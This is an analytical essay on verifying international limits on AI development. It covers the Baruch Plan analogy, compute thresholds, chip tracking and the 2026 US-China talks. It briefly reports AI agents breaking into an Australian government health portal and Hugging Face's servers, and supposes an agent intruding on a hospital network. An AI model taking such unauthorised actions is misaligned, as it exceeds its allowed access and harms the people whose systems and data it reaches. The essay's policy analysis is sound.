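In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and a year later it still had fewer than 20. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how American officials came to consider giving them up. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The committee did not think inspectors could reliably catch a country that ran its own uranium mines and plants. The authority would therefore own the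 world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. It would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada have a similar purpose.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect, but only after a survey of Soviet resources.

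Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the UN, replied within days with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months. Two UN committees would handle information sharing and make sure countries complied. Each government would punish its own offenders, and the veto would remain.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The commission dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed, according to the LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

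### Who had to go first

The order of the steps mattered because each side would be exposed if the other stopped halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn what uranium and plants the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, having given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan exposed the United States instead. If the Soviet Union built bombs in secret after the Americans had destroyed theirs, the United States would have neither weapons nor a reliable way of detecting them.

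The United States could have used a list of Soviet atomic plants to choose bombing targets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their state's existence. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who have studied this trade-off between transparency and security, think it helps explain why arms control is so rare.

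Soviet leaders also suspected that the plan would make the American monopoly permanent. Soviet scientists would have to stop before building a bomb, while American scientists would still know how to build one. Most UN members were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so an authority without a veto would probably favour the United States.

Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, which was probably a mistake. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's permission. By mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

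### What the failure implies for AI

In a 2025 study for RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they infer that a rival will never consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

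Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic about 1946, because they think several other obstacles would probably have defeated the plan even with better diplomacy. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and apparently didn't fear an arms race. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car.

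This makes 1946 a poor test of whether two governments can agree when both are frightened enough, because neither was. It is better evidence of the obstacles they would face. The problem of one country disarming while the other catches up is smaller for AI. China already trains advanced models, so it and the United States could stop on the same day.

AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little further advantage once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but nobody knows of such a plateau for AI. A single hidden AI project might completely change the balance of power, whereas a few hidden warheads would hardly have changed it in the later Cold War.

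The Acheson-Lilienthal committee also relied on the hope that chemists could "denature" reactor fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for producing electricity. Other scientists soon objected that this wouldn't work, and later research proved them right. Agreements on AI similarly need inspectors to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing, and nobody has yet shown that they can do so reliably.

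### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs require neither.

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 500 trillion operations a second in real training, so a thousand of them would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a company could train something similar with approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train another like it, though people could go on using the original. The ban would therefore apply to models much weaker than today's best.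 Scher and colleagues want the limit that low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, but only two weeks to perform 10^22. The chip limit therefore makes it hard to break the ban on large training runs in secret, but a small company could easily cross the lower threshold without telling anyone.

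To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. They would check whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones, and whether approved training used approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

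### Plan A's monitored sites

Plan A would also put chips at sites that both governments can check. *Plan A* calls these sites "whitesites", according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario. Auditors would track 98.5% of chips.

The remaining 1.5% could be a lot of chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s (an invented round number), 1.5% would be 300,000. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. A country with all the missing chips could train several such models.

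How much a secret project matters depends on whether legal AI development continues. Under Plan A, AI keeps improving at the monitored sites, which would have about 65 times as much computing power as all the hidden ones together, so a secret project would struggle to overtake them. Under the MIRI draft, legal development stops, and a secret project would only have to do better than models that no longer improve. Enforcing the MIRI draft would therefore require finding more of the chips. Plan A can tolerate more cheating, but the permitted models would themselves get closer to superintelligence.

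Plan A would also require companies to publish their methods, so the public could help its inspectors. MIRI's draft would instead ban much of the research. Publication makes it harder for anyone to gain a secret lead, but a country that left the agreement could use everything the others had published.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would make computing visible but not how they would make decisions. This is a serious gap, because if inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips and the owner called it a clerical error, somebody would have to decide whether the deal was over.

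### Which tools exist

Governments can already do some of this checking. Inspectors can count chips in a declared building. Satellites can spot large data centres being built, and electricity use gives some idea of how busy they are. New chips are fairly easy to follow because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder.

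Barnett suggests the crudest reliable check as a last resort, which is for countries to disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal few secrets, but the chips' owners would lose all the income from running existing models, so a government would have to be very frightened to accept it.

Cheaper checks need tools that nobody has finished. The main one is a way to tell what a cluster of chips is doing without reading the owner's data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable between a cluster and the outside world that would record the traffic for later checking. Neither country would have to trust the other's chips. The proposal is only a schematic design, and it deals with declared clusters, not hidden ones.

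IFP, an American think tank, recommends that industry and the US government set up places to test such hardware, offer prizes for better methods, and build one fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the tools are not ready. Plan A allows one to two years for developing them. This seems optimistic for equipment that has to withstand tampering by a superpower's engineers, although AI can now do much of the design work.

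Even a finished tool might be unacceptable for commercial or legal reasons, or because of the worries about sovereignty that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce limits on them, covers only technical feasibility.

### Hidden chips

A country could hide chips by smuggling them, keeping them in military bases, or stockpiling them during negotiations. A large stockpile would be hard to use unnoticed, because running 300,000 H100s would take around 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. But a thousand H100s would need less than two megawatts, which a large factory could easily conceal.

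A thousand hidden chips could exceed the MIRI limit in about three weeks, but the resulting model would be weaker than those already in use. Because the limit is so low, inspectors could miss some violations, provided they caught a cheat before it trained a model hundreds of times larger.

Military sites are the hardest to check. A government may refuse to open its bases even if it has no secret AI project, so its rival can't tell from a refusal whether it has one. Barnett thinks that even a country that honestly declares all its chips may be unable to prove that it has done so.

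A cheat could also divide the work among many small groups of chips, each within the legal limit. Training across distant sites is slower, but researchers are getting better at it. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. Each response would bring more ordinary businesses under surveillance.

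Home computers are less of a worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A by arguing that it mainly regulates specialised chips, which cost about $40,000 each. Hundreds of cheap chips are a poor substitute for one specialised chip because they have too little memory and lose time passing data to each other.

### Algorithms that need less computing

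The limits weaken as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to train a model falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then escape monitoring altogether. A hidden group of 16 chips that would need four years to train the model with today's algorithms could do it in about five months with algorithms from two years later.

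Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. Barnett cites estimates of average progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take just over 13 months. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong.

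This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips. The restrictions wouldn't have to work perfectly. In a separate paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10% would stretch those four years to about 42. But the guess depends on governments enforcing the ban, and progress might not slow in proportion if AI systems do the research.

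### Research that leaves no trace

Research is much harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, so much forbidden research could take place on legal equipment. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size.

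A small secret team would face some limits. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would eventually need more chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance leading models, and somebody might notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs.

Scher lists 28 ways to check research or discourage cheating, some of which are not ready to use. Inspectors could interview researchers, work permanently inside AI companies, and use AI to search the companies' code for forbidden methods. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Governments could also reward people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid such informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret state project in China would risk far more than their career, so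 Scher suggests offering them and their family asylum.

The ban on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. The 1972 convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An informant did expose the cheating, but about 15 years late, and exposure that late would be useless with AI.

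Automation will make informants less useful, because a secret project run mostly by AI systems has few people who might defect. But a government can monitor an AI system's every step without violating anyone's privacy, if it knows where the system is running.

A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy, because the weights of a leading open model take up only about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. Barnett therefore thinks that governments need to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, and that they may not know when they have reached that point.

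### How much distrust checking can replace

Inspectors don't need to be certain of catching every cheat. In the earlier invented example, a 40% chance of detection was enough if the punishment was severe, but 89% was needed if exposure only restarted the race. With full access to declared sites and good intelligence, inspectors' chance of detecting large training runs would probably exceed 40% and perhaps 89%. For small experiments, it would probably fall short of 40%. Verification could therefore replace a good deal of trust in a limit on computing power, but much less in a ban on research.

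Inspectors also can't convince a government that has decided not to believe them. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, and later searches found no such programme either. Finding nothing would be even weaker evidence of innocence with AI, because a secret AI project could be much smaller than a weapons programme.

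Sometimes governments detect cheating but can't stop it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that broke their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, years of complaints achieved nothing, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

A later leader can also leave an agreement. The United States abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without accusing Russia of cheating, because President George W. Bush wanted missile defences. After a withdrawal, it matters how quickly the country can resume AI development. Scher and colleagues admit that this could happen very quickly under their draft, because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to react. The draft keeps the chips because people want to go on using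 existing AI, and an agreement that took it away would be much harder to win support for.

### Whether trust has to come first

The United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other when they began to limit nuclear weapons, so they started with what each could check from outside. Their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, partly because the two countries couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell a test from an earthquake. In 1972 they limited missiles that their satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. *Cold War to Code War*, an article by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, describes those talks as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate and credits them with preparing the way for later cuts.

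Soviet leaders accepted regular inspections on their own territory only in 1987, after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy in many other ways. Early agreements may have helped create trust, but intrusive inspections seem to have required some trust already. That trust could also disappear after inspections had begun. American and Russian inspectors made more than 300 visits under the New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. But in 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let the American inspectors return.

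This sequence would be hard to repeat with AI. A satellite can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing, so a useful agreement would need intrusive inspection almost from the start. It took 24 years to get from the test ban to inspectors on Soviet soil, but Plan A assumes that governments have about ten years before someone can assemble computing power that nobody can track.

Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building and openness and work up to the full limits. The early steps could include exchanging reports of AI incidents, which the American and Chinese governments discussed in 2026. This would give officials some practice in dealing with each other, but they still wouldn't know whether they could detect a secret training run.

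A joint trial would help show whether the United States and China could check each other's promises about AI training. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to find out whether their instruments could check a limit on the size of explosions. The two governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. American and Chinese engineers could do something similar with two data centres that hold nothing secret. Each team would try to hide a forbidden training run, and the other would try to find it.

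## What the US-China talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. Their governments now have a dialogue on AI, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents and, according to one American official, an understanding about AI in war. They have not agreed on any limit on what their developers may build.

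American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and how to govern it. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI prudently.

### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported in *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A 'Turning Point' for AI in China and the US?") that he and Xi had a constructive exchange about AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told the programme that they had also agreed in principle on a channel for incidents.

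The American government presented the visit mainly as a commercial success. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with agreements meant to raise business and consumer confidence. Both governments said they wanted a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", which is a vague phrase.

Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had helped make talks on AI more pragmatic and that the long-term prospects were promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

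### Washington in September

The first session on AI took place during trade talks in New York, the weekend before the September summit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV's report of a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

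After the summit, each government published its own list of outcomes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI, which are nearly identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The versions differ slightly on when the next exchange would happen, with the American one saying "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

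These are the firmest results of the year, because both governments put them in writing. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what counts as an incident or what one side would have to tell the other. CCTV described the channel as regular and institutionalised, which goes further than the published texts.

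The leaders also differed on how strictly to control AI. Xi said in his opening remarks that AI must always stay under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### What "super intelligence" means in these texts

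The White House calls the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI in general. The two governments did not agree to discuss machines that far surpass humans. On September 29 Trump signed an order telling the American government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake.

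The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese version of the agreement has "AI" in the same places, and Chinese official reports have mostly used "AI" since. In November the state news agency wrote "AI" when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's.

The term is therefore not evidence that either government accepts the danger of ASI. A description of the danger itself, such as a reference to systems that improve themselves or resist correction, would be better evidence. Xi's remarks about human control come closer to this than anything in the American texts, though he could also have meant weapons or misbehaving software. The new name may make the subject harder to raise, since an American official who wants to discuss ASI now has to explain that the dialogue isn't named after it.

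### What the incident channel would have to do

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might suspect an American intelligence agency. A quick message from Washington, with enough technical detail for the engineers to verify it, could prevent retaliation. This would address Xiao Qian's worry that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

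But Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. CCTV reports that the company noticed only in August and told Australian officials by email on September 10. A channel between governments would have done little good during those months. For such a channel to help, companies need to monitor their agents closely and be required to report failures to their own government quickly.

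The receiving government also has to believe the message. A country caught hacking its rival could claim that an AI had done it by accident, so each side would want evidence, which might reveal how a company's models work. The receiving government must also be willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

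Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which carried encrypted text messages. The memorandum that created the hotline in June 1963 had an annex describing the equipment and the cable route, and the line was working by August. The public knows much less about the AI channel. Rudd said he understood that it was already running, but six weeks later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They may have settled these details in private.

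### Shenzhen in November

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is close to the parallel safety work that Matt Sheehan recommends. Bessent's remarks were the most specific public description of the dialogue's purpose.

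Trump and Xi met nine days later at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't specify any. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he didn't define the term.

By contrast, the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". In that list, AI sounds more like a business opportunity than a danger. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same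 gathering that regulation could hold back innovation. He could consistently accept a few guardrails with China while opposing global rules, but without a text it is hard to tell what he accepted.

### The understanding about military AI

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

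Xinhua's account doesn't mention the agreement, apart from Xi's general call for human control. Bessent was with Trump in Shenzhen and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, but the only detailed account comes from one American official speaking on television. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

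If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons but only for prudence in other military AI. It is also weaker, because both governments published the Lima statement, and because the words "major" and "involved" are vague. "Major" might or might not include a cyberattack on a power grid. A person could be "involved" by choosing each target, or by approving a list of 500 targets that an AI had chosen.

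A case from September illustrates the second problem. CCTV, citing CNN, reported that an AI-assisted American intelligence report had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officers looked at the report again and discovered how an analyst had produced it. Their check worked, so the case supports keeping humans involved. But if they hadn't checked, humans would still have made the decision to board, based on false information from an AI, and Bessent's formula would have allowed it.

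The understanding seems to require little of either government, since few commanders want a machine to start a major operation without them. A promise about who launches an attack also does not stop a company from training a system that nobody can control. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and that keeping the lead was the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

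### Whether the November session took place

It isn't clear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes described it as still to come. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean a formal session or just a conversation between the presidents. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session.

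The two governments could say that the presidents' own discussion satisfied the wording of the promise to hold an exchange, but presidents don't compare methods for testing models. Officials would have good reason to publicise any separate meeting, because missing the first deadline would cast doubt on the September agreement. The only clearly documented session of the new dialogue is the one in New York, which took place before the presidents announced the dialogue.

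### Why the two governments started talking

Fear of incidents can explain why AI became a more urgent subject, but not why it was on the agenda. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and in September people learned about the Australian break-in. An incident channel is a natural response. But Trump and Xi had agreed in May, before any of this happened, to hold AI talks, and if Rudd is right, they had already discussed the channel.

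Warnings from scientists and companies, at least those made in September, have the same problem with timing. They did attract attention, and Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) credits worries about catastrophic risk with putting AI at the top of the summit agenda. But OpenAI publicly asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats only in the week of the summit, after American officials had proposed an alert system. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that people at the company had discussed something like a "red telephone", and they may have suggested it privately earlier. The main request in the September warnings was to slow down, and nothing in the results reflects it.

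Trade bargaining explains where the talks took place and who led them. He Lifeng and Bessent are economic officials, and the New York agenda also covered tariffs and new boards for trade and investment. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property and the risks of advanced AI would be near the top of the September agenda. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. But if China was offering cooperation on AI in return for chips, the offer has not worked, since Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety at the summit.

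Trump and Xi also wanted successes to announce. They expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Bessent called their meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Leaders who meet that often need new agreements to show for it. A dialogue and a loosely defined channel meet that need because they sound important and don't require either leader to give anything up.

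Chinese commentators offered another explanation in the summer, according to Asia Times. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. This fits badly with the actions of American officials, who kept restricting chips and said publicly that they meant to stay ahead.

These motives can all operate at once, and outsiders can't read the minutes. Trade seems to explain the setting best, and the wish for a success explains why the commitments are so vague. Fear of incidents is the most likely reason the two sides chose an alert channel rather than, say, a joint research fund. None of these explanations requires either president to believe in ASI. The next few months should provide better evidence.

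| Main motive | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of incidents | Security and technical agencies run the channel, and a government reports an embarrassing failure of its own |
| Warnings from scientists and companies | Scientists join the delegations, and the agenda includes self-improving AI or limits on training |
| Trade bargaining | The AI talks stop if the tariff truce collapses, or one side trades a promise on AI for a concession on tariffs or chips |
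| Wish for a success | New announcements come at each summit, but officials do little between summits |

The presidents put off deciding whether to extend the tariff truce until the Miami meeting. If they don't extend it but AI specialists from both countries still meet in the new year, trade was probably not the main reason for the talks. Documents showing who first proposed the channel, and when, would be better evidence, but they may stay secret for decades.

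### How far up the ladder this goes

The talks have put both countries on the third rung of the five-rung ladder, channels between states, but not very firmly. The governments have held one documented session and agreed to set up an incident channel, though they have published no rules for using it. If they exchange methods for testing models, as Bessent expects, each could copy checks that work, which might also strengthen the second rung, domestic rules.

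The talks have not reached the fourth rung, binding limits. The military understanding does not qualify, because it concerns how armies use AI and neither government has offered a way to check it. Kratsios's statement counts against further progress, since he rejects the kind of outside control that inspections of American data centres would involve. China has gone further in its statements than in its commitments. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, a writer in *Qiushi* connected AI with human survival, but Xi is not reported to have asked Trump for any limit on development.

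Analysts disagree about how much such a start matters. CBS News reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts considered it important because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Some people interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought modest steps could lead to closer cooperation later. Geoffrey Hinton, interviewed in the CCTV programme, is hopeful because, he said, no country wants AI to take over. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid nuclear war because neither wanted one.

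Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, agrees that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. But she told ABC News that both also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal could strain even the current goodwill.

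The sceptics describe the current situation more accurately, because neither government has restrained its developers at all. Whether the talks are a real start depends on whether they continue. The precedent from 2024 is poor, since the Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. This time the two presidents keep meeting, which gives officials deadlines but also makes the dialogue depend on the two men getting on well. It would look more durable if specialists met on their own schedule, and if one government used the channel to report the first serious incident before the other learned of it from the news.

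## Why other governments might accept or reject limits set by two powers

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two leading developers of AI and leave about 190 other governments to decide whether to join. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join. They think that American and Chinese influence would win over many reluctant governments, that others would want security and access to AI infrastructure, and that sanctions could deal with those that still refused. They also expect governments to become more willing as they learn about the danger.

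The invented numbers used earlier partly support this. A country with no chance of winning the race gets 0 if the winner keeps control of its superintelligence and −100 if it doesn't. If the risk of losing control is 10%, the race is worth −10 to that country, so almost any agreement would be better. Most countries are in this position, and they should want the United States and China to stop racing, even more than Americans and Chinese do.

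A country can want others to stop developing superintelligence without wanting to sign an agreement itself. If the two largest developers halted, it would get most of the safety whether or not it signed. By staying out, it could avoid inspections, keep the right to build its own AI and perhaps ask for a reward for joining later. Its decision would probably depend on what it would have to give up under the limits, which great power it relies on, and whether it thought the rules were fair.

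### States that supply the chips

The MIRI plan relies on tracking every new AI chip, which is possible because so few companies can make them. Production depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, two or three companies, mainly South Korean, that make nearly all the fast memory, and Japanese suppliers of other equipment and chemicals. If one of these countries refused to cooperate, governments outside the agreement could keep buying whatever it sold.

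After the United States and China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have the most to lose. Under the draft agreement, nobody could sell chipmaking equipment, even to another member, unless both Washington and Beijing consented. The two could also cap the number of AI chips produced each year. The agreement would ban research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, although such improvements are much of what customers pay for. Taiwan's TSMC had about 84,000 employees in 2025. In 2024, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had 47,000 and the Dutch equipment maker ASML had 44,000. The three governments would probably want compensation.

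Other governments would probably go along with limits set by the United States and China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld permission for ASML to send its most advanced machines to China. The Netherlands and Japan restricted more equipment in 2023, although China was one of ASML's largest markets. A worldwide halt would cost them much more, but they would find it even harder to refuse if China was asking too.

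Taiwan is a special case because China claims it and most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. But Taiwan ratified that treaty in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations. This time it would have to accept rules that Beijing had helped to write and could stop others from changing. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips discourages a Chinese attack, and a halt would reduce that need. Taiwan could hardly defy the United States, which supplies most of its weapons, but it might ask for a firmer promise of protection, which Beijing would oppose.

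### Allies that could build or host advanced AI

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight. Several of them are American allies that could build or host advanced AI. Google DeepMind is based in London, the developer Mistral is based in France, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres.

Some of these governments want limits more than Washington does. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about a plan to regulate AI, and Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. In September 2026, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page paper suggesting a global supervisory regime to keep AI under human control.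 Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction and called for binding limits.

These allies would be less happy about leaving the decisions to others. In 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and Miotti reports that Anthropic had to disable both. An order from Washington can therefore cut an ally off from the best AI overnight. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) urged Canada and the European Union to demand more information about unreleased models. They would have the same complaint about a treaty that gave only American and Chinese officials the full inspection results.

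Washington has also been pressing its partners to call AI "super intelligence". Bello objects that if the term covers every AI system, it can no longer mark where stricter checks should begin. In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee used neither term and wrote about "advanced intelligence technologies", a small example of how partners can avoid an American demand without openly refusing it.

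Some American allies would like the United States alone to lead in setting limits. At a G7 lunch in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. As Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), Canada was in favour but nothing binding came of it. Such an alliance would include the Europeans but leave out China, without which a halt is impossible.

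### States that want AI for development

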